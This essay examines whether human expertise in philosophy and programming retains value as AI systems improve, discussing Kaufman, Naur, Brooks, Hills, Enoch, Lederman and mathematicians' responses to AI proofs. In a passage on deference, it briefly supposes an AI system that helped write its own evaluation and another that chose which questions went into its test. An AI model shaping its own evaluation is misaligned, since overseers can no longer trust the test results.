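Readers may have less reason to work through a difficult passage if an AI wrote it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a philosopher posting as Meme describes giving Claude a half-written paper to finish and finding some of its reasoning hard to follow. Meme had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author would make sense to anyone who worked at it, but had no such confidence in Claude's writing. This matters in philosophy because the most valuable texts are often the hardest, and few people would spend a month on ten pages of Kant if there were an even chance that the pages made no sense.

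Eric Schwitzgebel, whose post prompted those comments, builds on this to argue that readers have limited time, and that an expert's choice of the words is evidence that a text deserves some of it. Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is already strong evidence, so knowing that the author is human adds little. Another commenter answered that published papers vary widely even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any referee. Schwitzgebel's reason is good for now, but it depends on his claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". It would be much weaker if readers found over several years that hard passages by some model were usually worth the effort.

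### A voice in a conversation

Kaufman's main objection would apply even then. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, because a philosopher's work expresses one person's history and outlook, and readers want that as well as the argument. He also thinks philosophy is a conversation, as it was for Socrates. Its disputes never end in a "pile of truths", so nobody can say that only the result matters, whoever produced it. Since software has no outlook and cannot take part in a conversation, he concludes that its output is not a contribution to philosophy. He is especially scornful of philosophers in large departments, with two dozen colleagues down the corridor, who prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT".

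*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who found the models of the time too neutral and passive and got more out of talking to people. Users can now tell a model to keep attacking their position, which addresses some of the complaint. This doesn't answer Kaufman's point, because a model that attacks on request still has no view of its own at stake.

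Several of the 49 replies to Kaufman's post dispute his claim that philosophy does not accumulate truths. The philosopher David Wallace argued that settled questions, such as whether atoms exist, leave philosophy and are no longer counted as its progress. He added that the rejection of chattel slavery looks like permanent progress too. One reply warned that a moral consensus can collapse quickly, and pointed to recent politics in several industrial countries. Nobody in the thread answered Wallace's point about atoms. Kaufman later wrote that he had never denied that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the kind many philosophers imagine.

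Formal philosophy is a harder case for him. A commenter points out that logic, and parts of metaphysics and the philosophy of science, consist of proofs. Kurt Gödel had a distinctive outlook, but nobody needs to know it to use his incompleteness theorem, and a stranger's proof would have been just as good. The commenter adds that explaining what such a result means for philosophy is less exact, and an outlook may matter again there.

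A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, the commenter who replied that philosophers accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail, calls the search for this knowledge "combinatorial mapping". A philosopher takes a new claim, such as that the felt qualities of experience are social conventions, and tries objections until one works. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations.

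*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a 2024 essay by Noichl, describes an early version of such a map. He used language models to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers in the philosophy of AI and to record whether each author argued for or against them. On the resulting chart, papers that defend the Chinese room argument (John Searle's case that a computer could handle Chinese symbols perfectly without understanding Chinese) sit apart from papers that reject it. The chart is useful, but it shows only where philosophers stand, not which of them are right.

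Jimenez-Cordero concedes to Kaufman that if philosophy is an expression of the human condition, AI cannot do it for people even in principle, "although it may start doing philosophy for itself".

Wallace frames the disagreement by asking where the value of *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, lies. If it lies in the process by which Dennett came to write the book, then a machine cannot do philosophy. If it lies in what the book did for its readers, most of whom never met Dennett, then the answer depends on whether a machine could write a book that good. Wallace says that none can now and guesses, without much confidence, that none will soon.

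Wallace's question also separates two things that Kaufman treats as one, literature and conversation. People still enjoy Montaigne's company on the page long after his death, but a conversation needs somebody who can answer. If philosophy is like literature, a machine might one day write something with a voice worth hearing. The absence of a person rules out machine philosophy completely only if philosophy is a conversation. But then reading Montaigne isn't quite philosophy either, and Kaufman names him as one of the discipline's great figures.

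One of the longest comments in the thread became a test case. In it, someone posting as Roger of Invisible America argues that a machine can change philosophical inquiry without being a philosopher, as libraries and logical notation have done. Another reader ran the comment through Pangram, an AI detector, and reported that Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated. Roger neither confirmed nor denied this, but replied that even if Pangram was right, that would not make any of his sentences false or any of his inferences fail.

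He was right about the sentences. But a reader who spent an evening composing a reply to Roger, then learned that nobody had written the comment, could reasonably feel cheated. Kaufman has this loss of company in mind. He needs to show that it also makes the argument worse as philosophy, and the comparison with literature doesn't show that. Another commenter defends the effort itself, because a person may gain something by reaching an insight that they would not gain by receiving it.

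### Reading the dead

P. D. Magnus, the philosopher who writes News For Wombats, argues that if models wrote philosophy for other models to read, the result "wouldn't be philosophy". He starts from his objection that models can't be relied on for Descartes's exact words. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that philosophers need their old original texts in a way that scientists don't. A physicist, for example, can have a full career without reading Newton. Magnus's argument is that what models wrote for each other would not include the history of philosophy as people now practise it.

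A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument describes asking Claude to find the source of a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named several wrong works and, after the commenter gave it the right one, invented the book and line numbers. This looks like a failure of recall, which an agent could avoid by opening the poem.

Magnus allows that there may be a way around the problem, but calls that a guess about the future. It is less of a guess now that there are attempts such as Clay's prototype, which records sources and rival readings, although Clay has not published figures on the accuracy of the prototype's interpretations.

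Galen Strawson, commenting on Kaufman's post, gives a better reason to worry than misquotation. Dennett used to say that philosophers should study history to avoid repeating the tempting mistakes of clever people. Strawson adds that past philosophers also got things right that people now get wrong. To recover such an insight, a reader has to take an old text seriously even when it conflicts with current opinion. A model's training data contains Descartes's *Meditations* in a few translations and an enormous number of textbook summaries of it, so the model probably leans towards the textbook reading, as students do at first. Testing whether models can get past that reading would be more useful than arguing from how training works. Researchers could give a model the Latin text, ask for the best case against the standard reading, and have specialists judge the result alongside work by graduate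 students.

### New ideas

Philosophy worth reading offers a new insight, and Strohmaier's remark about minor technical points suggests that models seldom have one. He says sceptics expect AI philosophy to consist of forgettable papers that nobody wants to discuss. In 2024, Noichl set up debates between several models and found that they mostly repeated clichés.

Noichl also warned that people who announce what AI can't do often have to correct themselves a few months later. As an example of a weakness, he had himself written that models could not reliably say which European countries begin with Q. Shortly afterwards he used a newer model to check the essay for typing errors, and the response included the correct answer, that there are none.

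A commenter on Kaufman's post argues that models must be unoriginal because they produce statistically average text, and compares them to a ball that can roll in any direction but never leaves the table, an image from the ninth-century Chinese poet Du Mu. A mathematician who works in AI replied that averaging describes only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the general error of inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers first trained it to predict the next one. The same reasoning would imply that people do nothing but reproduce, because evolution selected them for it. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that models write text that isn't in their training data, although researchers still disagree about how well models handle problems unlike any in that data.

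Mathematics is the strongest evidence against the view that models can only average existing writing. Strohmaier mentions that a model disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry, and no average of existing mathematical writing would have contained the disproof. But proofs can be checked, and Strohmaier admits that nobody has specialised these systems for originality in philosophy. The mathematician in Kaufman's thread could not think of a way to do it. As he understands it, having a second model grade the first one's essays helps only a little, because models judge such writing about as well as they write it. He added that models had already far exceeded what he once thought they would ever do, and that he no longer likes to say "never".

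A small technical point can be original. In 1963 many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself then gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge. Philosophers have argued about such cases ever since.

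A program like the one Strohmaier proposes might well have found that story, but somebody would still have had to notice that, unlike most of the program's finds, it undermined a definition people cared about. So what critics call a lack of originality in models may partly be a lack of judgement about which of their points matter. Nothing Strohmaier or Noichl describes shows that machines can't acquire this judgement, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to train it.

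### Good texts and real philosophy

Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* on a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars. In interviews, the scholars kept denying that AI had any philosophical standing, yet they credited its answers with originality when they rated them without knowing the source. Weinberg half-jokingly suggests that they may have been moving the goalposts. They could also have been answering two different questions, whether the texts were good and whether producing them was doing philosophy.

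The arguments from feeling and from originality are about the quality of the texts. Both would be hard to defend if a machine wrote a paper on obligation that specialists in ethics found deep and new. The same is true of the part of Magnus's argument about handling sources, and of Dreyfus's claim about rules, which learned systems have already refuted.

No machine-written paper, however good, would refute the arguments from meaning and from voice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could admire every line and still hold that the model hadn't said anything. Kaufman could agree that the reasoning was excellent and still deny that a philosopher had offered it to anyone. Magnus's conclusion that a discipline without its history would not be philosophy is also a claim about what deserves to be called philosophy.

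Goldstein wrote in August, after his experiment with Claude, that "AIs can now do philosophy", and Kaufman called this a "bald-faced assertion". More and better papers by Claude would support Goldstein's claim about what a machine can write, but they would neither support nor weaken Kaufman's idea of a conversation. Whether it matters that a person meant the work depends on the reader. An AI laboratory that consults Pensatura about how far to trust an evaluation needs a good answer and has little reason to care whether a person meant it, while someone who reads philosophy for the company of another mind has good reason to care.

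## The case that a programmer's expertise is more than writing code

Programmers who defend their expertise can't argue, as Kaufman does about philosophy, that people value the work for the connection to its author, because hardly anyone uses payroll software for that reason. Most argue from results instead. They think that software goes wrong when nobody understands it, and that a programmer's real skill is understanding it and deciding what to build. Most of their arguments still come from two 1980s papers, one by Peter Naur and one by Fred Brooks.

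### A program in its builders' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding their *theory* of the program. He considered code and documentation secondary, and thought they could never fully pass the theory on.

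His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written a good compiler for one language. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of that language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under a contract, group A gave group B the annotated code, full documentation, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

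Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that were already in the compiler and described at length in its documentation. Instead, they added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

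With that help, group B finished its compiler. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

A smaller program shows how this happens. Suppose an online shop calculates every price using a single list of discounts, and the owner wants a new discount for staff. One programmer adds it to the list. Another, who hasn't understood what the list is for, adds a check for staff to the checkout page. Both versions charge the right amount and pass the same tests. A year later the owner wants receipts to show every discount. The receipt code can read them from the list, but a staff discount added to the checkout page will be missing, and somebody will have to find out why.

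Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on their knowledge of it and on the annotated code. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, but regularly ran into difficulties that the installers cleared up easily.

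These are two anecdotes, and Naur had no comparison group. Perhaps group B only needed another month with the documentation. But people who disagree with him about AI accept the basic point. Goedecke writes in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that every working programmer knows they have to build a mental model of what code does before they can change it.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a student must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and recognise similar cases. Naur thought nobody could write down criteria for this kind of similarity, just as nobody could for recognising a face or a tune.

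He listed what programmers can do if they have a program's theory:

- They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with.
- They can justify why each part is the way it is.
- They can respond well to a request for a change, because they see what it has in common with things the program already does.

Group B's proposals failed on the last of these.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone. He acknowledged that new programmers nearly always know something of the original team's thinking, but warned that they may arrive at a different theory that doesn't quite fit the code, and thought they would usually do better to start afresh. A new programmer learns the theory of a living program by working closely with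 people who already have it, much as a music student learns to play under a teacher's guidance.

Dave Gauer (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, applies this to language models. They train on the text that programmers produced, and the text isn't the theory. He borrows an image from Ryle, in which a farmer has to dig and lay gravel to make a path before he can stroll along it. Gauer argues that programmers get their theories by making the path, while a model has only ever seen finished paths. When a model answers questions about a program and seems to have a theory of it, he calls that an illusion.

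### Deciding what to build

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987; first published in 1986) divides the difficulties of producing software into *accidental* ones, which come from the tools of the day, and *essential* ones, which come from the nature of software. Having to think about bits and registers was an accidental difficulty, and languages such as FORTRAN removed much of it. Brooks wrote that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The essential difficulty is working out a large set of interlocking concepts in exact detail, and it remains however the programmer writes them down.

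Brooks predicted that no single development in the next ten years would bring even a tenfold improvement. By Amdahl's formula, removing every accidental difficulty would make the work ten times faster only if those difficulties took up 90% of it, and Brooks thought they took up much less. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay by a web developer, makes the same calculation for language models. Brooks had told managers to expect coding to take about a sixth of a project's time. At that share, a model that wrote code instantly would make the whole project only 1.2 times as fast.

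But that figure depends on which tasks the model does. Brooks's schedule also set aside half the time for testing and a third for planning, and agents now test and debug their own code. If agents made coding and testing instant, the project would be three times as fast. If they also did the planning, the formula would set no limit. Brooks's distinction identifies the hard part of the work, but it can't by itself show that only people can do it.

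Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. "The client does not know what he wants," he wrote, and usually doesn't know which questions to answer. He added that clients who ask for something that works like their old paper system never want exactly that. Suppose a clinic replaces its appointment book with software that allows one patient per slot. The receptionist used to put a second patient into a slot if the first was often late, but she never told the programmers because she didn't think of it as a rule.

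Siddhartha Rai, an AI engineer, argues in the CACM article *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* that a model can easily write a standard program for sorting a list, but that writing one useful to a business requires knowing what the records are, what to sort them by, where to get them and how to present the result. Some of this information is scattered over many documents, and some is only in the heads of the people who designed the system.

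Agents can now close part of this gap. They ask questions before they build, as benn found, and an agent with five years of the clinic's appointment books could find the double bookings and ask about them, but it couldn't find a need that doesn't appear in any records.

AI can also help with the essential difficulty by speeding up the rough prototyping that Brooks recommended. He thought that no client could specify a modern program correctly before trying some versions of it. Agents make prototypes much faster to build, so the receptionist could try one on Monday, complain, and have another on Tuesday. She would still have to notice what was wrong, but she might need less help from a programmer to get it fixed.

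### Supervising the machine

Three Carnegie Mellon professors, Mary Shaw, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks, restated the case for design skill in *IEEE Software* in 2026. *AI Tools Makes Design Skills More Important than Ever* (2025), a blog post by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, quotes their list of what a programmer must do when a machine writes the code. They must specify what they want, determine whether the code does that, judge its quality, repair it, and decide whether the specification described what they intended, which the professors say it often doesn't. They compare people who lack these skills to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who could start the magic but not control it. They want students to learn by studying excellent programs in depth, as architects study buildings, rather than mainly by writing their own.

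Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift and the compiler system LLVM, described a modern version of group B's mistake in the interview *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025). A senior engineer let an agent work on a bug report. The agent's change removed the symptom, but Lattner said it was completely wrong. Merging it would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand and added a lot of code in the wrong place. The team caught it in review. Lattner worried about the habit of not trying to understand the problem, because improving a product over the years depends on "the team understanding the architecture of the code".

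Four months later Lattner reviewed a C compiler written by a different set of agents, many copies of Claude that a researcher at Anthropic had run in parallel. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the result a milestone because the AI had kept a large system coherent and preserved its architecture while correcting its errors. In Willison's (2026) summary of the review, AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

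That is a large concession, because group B failed to keep its compiler's structure intact. But group B had to extend a design that other people had made. The agents were building a new compiler of a kind that programmers have written and discussed for decades, so the training data included many good designs. The result is strong evidence that agents can follow a sound architecture, and weaker evidence that they can take over an unfamiliar one.

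### Programmers have heard this before

People have predicted the end of programming almost since it began. Tim O'Reilly, who has spent more than 40 years in the computer industry, recalls that the first programmers connected circuits by hand for each calculation. Later ones entered binary instructions with switches, then wrote assembly language, then FORTRAN and COBOL. Each change made earlier skills less necessary, but the number of programmers grew each time.

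Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, say that FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that people without training would soon write their own programs. In the 1980s people had similar hopes for fourth-generation languages (often taken to include SQL), in which users would describe the result they wanted instead of the steps, and for CASE tools, which would generate code from diagrams. Brooks wrote at the time that nothing convincing had come of programming with pictures, and that people had been expecting "automatic programming" for almost 40 years. His colleague David Parnas said the phrase had always meant programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had.

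The number of programmers in the United States grew from near zero around 1950 to millions. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, where machines reduced the number of workers. People can eat only so much, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign of a limit.

O'Reilly calculates that if AI makes programmers ten times as productive but there are 20 times as many uses for software, the world needs twice as many programmers. In general, the number needed grows only if demand grows faster than output per programmer. If AI did 99% of the work and each programmer produced 100 times as much, demand would have to grow a hundredfold just to keep the same number employed. If AI did all the work, no growth in demand would create jobs for programmers. Demand for software has grown remarkably fast in the past, but that history can't show how much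 of the work will still need people.

Not everyone's expertise survived the earlier changes, either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for over two decades American labour statistics have separated programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, from software engineers. Programming has been shrinking as an occupation, and it pays much less than software engineering. This supports the view that design is the valuable skill, but it is little comfort to people whose expertise was mostly in writing code.

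Failed predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. Lattner led Tesla's Autopilot software team in 2017 and was convinced that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. He now cites that prediction as a warning against excitement about AI. But driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so it would have been a mistake to conclude in 2021 that they never would.

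### When the tool makes design decisions

The history is less reassuring because the new tools do a different job. A FORTRAN compiler decides where in memory to keep a number, whereas a language model can decide what should happen when a customer presses the payment button twice, as the payments engineer in 机器之心's account found.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich in which people *decide* what to build, *execute* the plan and *deliver* the result. They say AI has compressed only the middle layer, execution. They accept that AI will make more of the decisions over time, but argue that this won't leave people with less to decide. Once every company can hand a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex.

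The argument also depends on people being better than AI at the harder decisions when they reach them. In chess, players didn't find a higher kind of move that computers couldn't make. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society can require a person to be responsible for the software, as law and liability already do in many industries, but such a rule would apply even if that person's judgement added nothing.

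### Rebuilding the theory on demand

Another reply to Naur's case against replacing programmers is that a machine might get the theory from the code. Naur doubted this partly because he thought nobody could write rules for recognising similarity. Dreyfus made the same point about experts, and models that learn from examples have weakened both arguments.

Goedecke thinks that agents build theories, because their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess and revising it. He often races them to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He can't believe that anyone or anything could debug a million lines of code without a theory. But he still rejects about 80% of his agents' output after a glance, usually because it doesn't fit his own theory of the system, and only about 10% ends up in changes he submits.

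In his view the bigger problem is memory. An agent starts each session knowing nothing about the program and has to rebuild its theory of it. In Naur's terms, it revives a dead program every time. This takes time, and two sessions may arrive at different theories. For example, an agent on Monday might put the staff discount in the shop's discount list, and an agent on Tuesday might decide that the list is for customers only.

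One response is to write the theory down. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view, arguing that because agents forget, the theory has to be kept outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a programming system based on the idea that well-written prose can convey a theory very effectively. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites some supporting evidence, a study in which a model followed a program's intended design better after researchers gave it a document describing the architecture.

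Group B also had such documents but missed what was in them. Agents seem to make the same mistake, partly because they stop looking. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round of a project but only 35.4% by the fifth. That may be easier to fix than group B's failure to understand, because developers can make an agent read the code again, while nobody could make group B see what group A saw.

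### How to tell whether an AI has the theory

Gauer would say that no performance could show that a model has a theory, because a model could only imitate having one. This fits badly with the definition he relies on, Ryle's, in which having a theory means being able to do certain things and explain them. Ryle spent much of his career arguing against the idea that intelligence is something hidden behind what a person does. If an agent could do everything on Naur's list, Gauer would need a different definition to deny that it had the theory.

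*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests part of this by having agents explore automatically generated programs of about 30 files. The agents could take only 20 actions, such as opening a file, and after every three they had to write a map of which files depended on which and what rules the design followed. The agent that found the most dependencies, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, recovered about 60% of them. It did much better when it could see its earlier maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro at one point lost 12 correct connections between one map and the next. This was a small pilot with one run per program, and newer models have replaced those it tested. It also leaves out most of what Naur meant, because a generated program has no users whose work the agent could relate it to, and nobody whose design choices the agent could explain.

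A better test would repeat Naur's compiler case. Researchers would choose a private program, so that no model could have trained on its code, with some of its builders still available. They would give the code and documentation to AI agents and to experienced programmers who had never seen it. The agents, the programmers and one of the builders would each propose designs for the same 30 changes. The other builders would judge, without knowing who made each proposal, whether it used the existing structure or damaged it. They would also ask the participants why particular parts are the way they are, including some questions that the documentation doesn't answer.

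Naur's view implies that anyone working from the text alone will do clearly worse than the builders. If the agents matched the builders from the text alone, that would refute his claim that nobody can recover a theory from documentation. If the agents matched the builders only after months of working with the team and remembering what they learned, Naur would be right about how theories spread but wrong that only people can hold them. If the agents did no better than the outside programmers, his position would stand.

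The researchers should then let the agents make the next 200 changes alone and ask the builders to re-examine the structure, because the damage to group B's compiler took years to become obvious. Claude Code can't yet serve as this trial, because in June people who know the program were still approving Claude's changes.

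## The case that human understanding keeps its value even if machines do the work as well

Naur's defence of programmers would fail if agents could do everything on his list. Others defend human expertise without claiming that machines are worse. They grant that a machine may one day write better papers or design better programs than people do, but argue that a person who understands the subject still has something worth having. One reader's understanding of Kant doesn't diminish another's, and on this view a machine's wouldn't either.

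### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills made this idea precise in a 2009 paper on moral testimony, which means learning what is right or wrong from someone else's word. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she has good reason to trust, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why it is.

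Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose the friend's reason was that farms make animals suffer for the sake of a minor pleasure. A week later, someone offers Eleanor a steak from a cow that lived well and died of old age. If she understood the reason, she could see that it doesn't apply here and ask whether there is another. Since she doesn't, she has to ask her friend again. Hills also separates knowing why from understanding why, because Eleanor might be able to repeat a reason her friend had told her without seeing what it implies about the steak.

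These abilities are very close to the ones Naur took from Ryle, but Naur wanted programmers to have them because programs decay without them. Hills thinks people need them to do the right thing reliably, to justify themselves to others and to act well. For example, a good person returns a lost wallet because its owner needs it, and someone who returns it only because an adviser said to deserves less credit. People would still need these abilities to act well even if the adviser never made a mistake.

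David Enoch defended *deference*, which means believing something because a trusted source says so, without grasping the reasons. His 2014 argument is about risk to other people. Suppose a hospital manager who allocates scarce beds wrongs ten patients in every hundred, and a colleague would wrong only four. If the manager insists on deciding for herself, she wrongs six more patients in every hundred for the sake of her own moral development. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may lack something valuable, but he thinks she has no right to pursue it by putting patients at greater risk.

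Enoch seems right about the manager's immediate decision, but this is compatible with most of Hills's view, because the manager can follow her colleague today and work through the reasons in the evening. Enoch's argument also requires an adviser who is better than the person deferring. If a machine only matches the experts, an expert protects nobody by deferring to it, though a novice might protect many people by doing so.

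Clay wants Pensatura to provide "philosophy on demand", fast enough to inform important decisions. Suppose it gives the AI laboratory in his example a correct recommendation about the system that helped write its own evaluation, and the laboratory's director follows it without reading the argument. Enoch's argument implies that she acts well if she has good reason to think the machine is more reliable than she is. A month later, it turns out that another system chose which of the researchers' questions went into its test, though it didn't write any of them. Because the director knows only the first recommendation and not the argument for it, she has to ask again.

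Someone who has stored a machine's argument could study it until she could handle a new case herself, and her understanding would then have come from a machine. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, treats one kind of understanding as a skill and argues that no current or near-future algorithm has it, but that people and communities can use algorithms to increase their own. However, a customer who buys answers because they arrive quickly is unlikely to spend an evening studying the reasons behind them.

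Deference achieves much less when nobody's welfare depends on the answer. Suppose a machine correctly tells a student that people have free will, and the student believes it. He can't say what kind of freedom it meant, or whether people would still have it if the laws of physics fixed every choice in advance. He has a true belief but almost nothing of what made the question interesting. Enoch's argument gives him no reason to stop there, since nobody gets hurt if he keeps thinking. Lazar takes a similar view in launching his Oxford series. Weinberg reports that its editors see philosophical progress as more than "the accumulation of true claims".

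### Losing the chance to discover

People can understand something that others understood long ago, but they can't discover it again. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman discusses the fear that machines will leave people nothing to discover. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen. If machines make every discovery first, Lederman reasons, people will no longer be able to lead lives devoted to discovery. That could be an irreparable loss if discovery is valuable in its own right.

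Lederman rejects this argument, though he would like it to be right because he grew up thinking of discoveries as the great prizes of life. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had been worse, since he still saved all those patients. Lederman concludes that what matters is what a discovery brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a real problem, and not who made it first.

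The example offers limited comfort because the alien never told anyone about its discovery. An AI that found the next penicillin would presumably share it, so a chemist who rediscovered it a year later would save no one. The chemist would still have the joy and the understanding, but not the good effects, which were most of the value of Fleming's discovery.

Lederman considers this kind of loss for work in general. He thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world without needs would have less of this good. But he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of suffering and disease because you lose the chance to be a hero. He also thinks that love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for this loss.

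Lederman compares the grief he expects to feel for his profession to that of old people in the Alpine valley where his in-laws live. The valley's dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and chestnuts dried and then boiled with seasoning. Young people there no longer speak these dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people mourn this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal, and Lederman expects to feel the same. He accepts that understanding some truths is good whoever reached them first, and that people will still need to weigh arguments for themselves when machines find the new ones. This consoles him little, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it.

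Lederman doesn't grieve for every lost skill. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π that he had calculated by hand, and almost 200 of them were wrong. Shanks later spent years on a table of reciprocals that a 1940s machine could have made in a day. Lederman is sad for Shanks but doesn't miss calculation by hand. Many programmers may come to feel the same way about typing code, but still miss knowing a large system well.

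Lederman's deeper fear, shared with the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is that a superintelligence will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Today he can follow enough of other people's work to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. Losing that would threaten the case for understanding more than the loss of priority does, because nobody can value their understanding of a theory that no human can follow. People could still understand Kant, but not the best philosophy of their own time.

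According to Weinberg's (2026) October summary in *Mini-Heap*, the philosopher Daniel Greco argues that if people lose something significant when AI beats them to a discovery, that seems to imply that they gained something significant too. A researcher who has spent 20 years looking for a cure for a disease, for example, loses a great deal if a machine finds it first. She loses so much because the cure matters, which is also why patients gain.

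The connection is looser for a puzzle that has no practical use but that people have enjoyed working on for a century. Once a machine solves it, nobody can be the first to solve it, and the world may learn only that some statement is true. How much people gain then depends on whether anyone goes on to understand the solution. The gain and the loss can also fall on different people, as when the cure helps patients all over the world but leaves the researcher to find something else to do with her life.

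In a paper that Weinberg's *Mini-Heap* linked earlier in October, the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie argues that people are justified in thinking it is bad for AI to take over creative and caring activities, and that AI poses "two different existential threats" to valuing practices. Condolence letters are a simple example of how AI could damage a practice through which people show what they value. A letter comforts a widow partly because somebody spent an evening writing it. If most people use AI to write theirs, she can't tell which letters took an evening, and a friend who still writes his own can no longer show her that he cared enough to do it.

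Something similar could happen in a philosophy seminar. If half the participants bring objections that a machine wrote, the others can't tell whether a colleague believes what she is saying, and the conversation that Kaufman values becomes harder to have. This would also hurt people who never wanted to be first at anything, so the loss can't be only a private grief of professors. Lederman could agree and still think that the new world was better overall, as he does about the valley. But even if a change is good on balance, people needn't stop trying to save what it destroys. A department can, for example, ask its members to leave their machines outside the seminar room.

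### The mathematicians' declaration

Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration in September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest problems in mathematics. In the declaration, which Tao, one of the 25, posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, they fitted into a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions in a rush and leave that work undone. The medallists fear that without people willing to do it, ideas from AI would "never become fully alive". They expect other professions to face the same problem, because years of training have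 traditionally developed people's understanding as well as producing results.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. As he reconstructs it, he took the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and calculated the differences between neighbours, 7, 19, 37 and 61, hoping to see why none of them was a cube. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found by experiment that if you repeatedly take differences of *n*th powers, you always end up with the same number repeated, 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He never got a proof of the theorem, but his attempt helped him understand the topic much better when his teachers later covered it, which reading a finished proof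 at 11 would not have done.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that some mathematicians, himself included, want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. The case for understanding gives such people less comfort, because a machine that solves the problem takes away what they wanted most. His research group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans prove them. Language models now do this without the group's insights, and he says that one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. He still thinks that finding out how humans prove theorems is valuable.

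Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less attached to understanding, which he calls "in some sense, a luxury". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. He adds that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that GPS now does it for people with no expertise. The comparison suits a payroll program, since the company only wants the right people to get the right amounts. It is a poor match for the student's question about free will, because sailors wanted to know where they were, while the student wanted to know why the answer was true.

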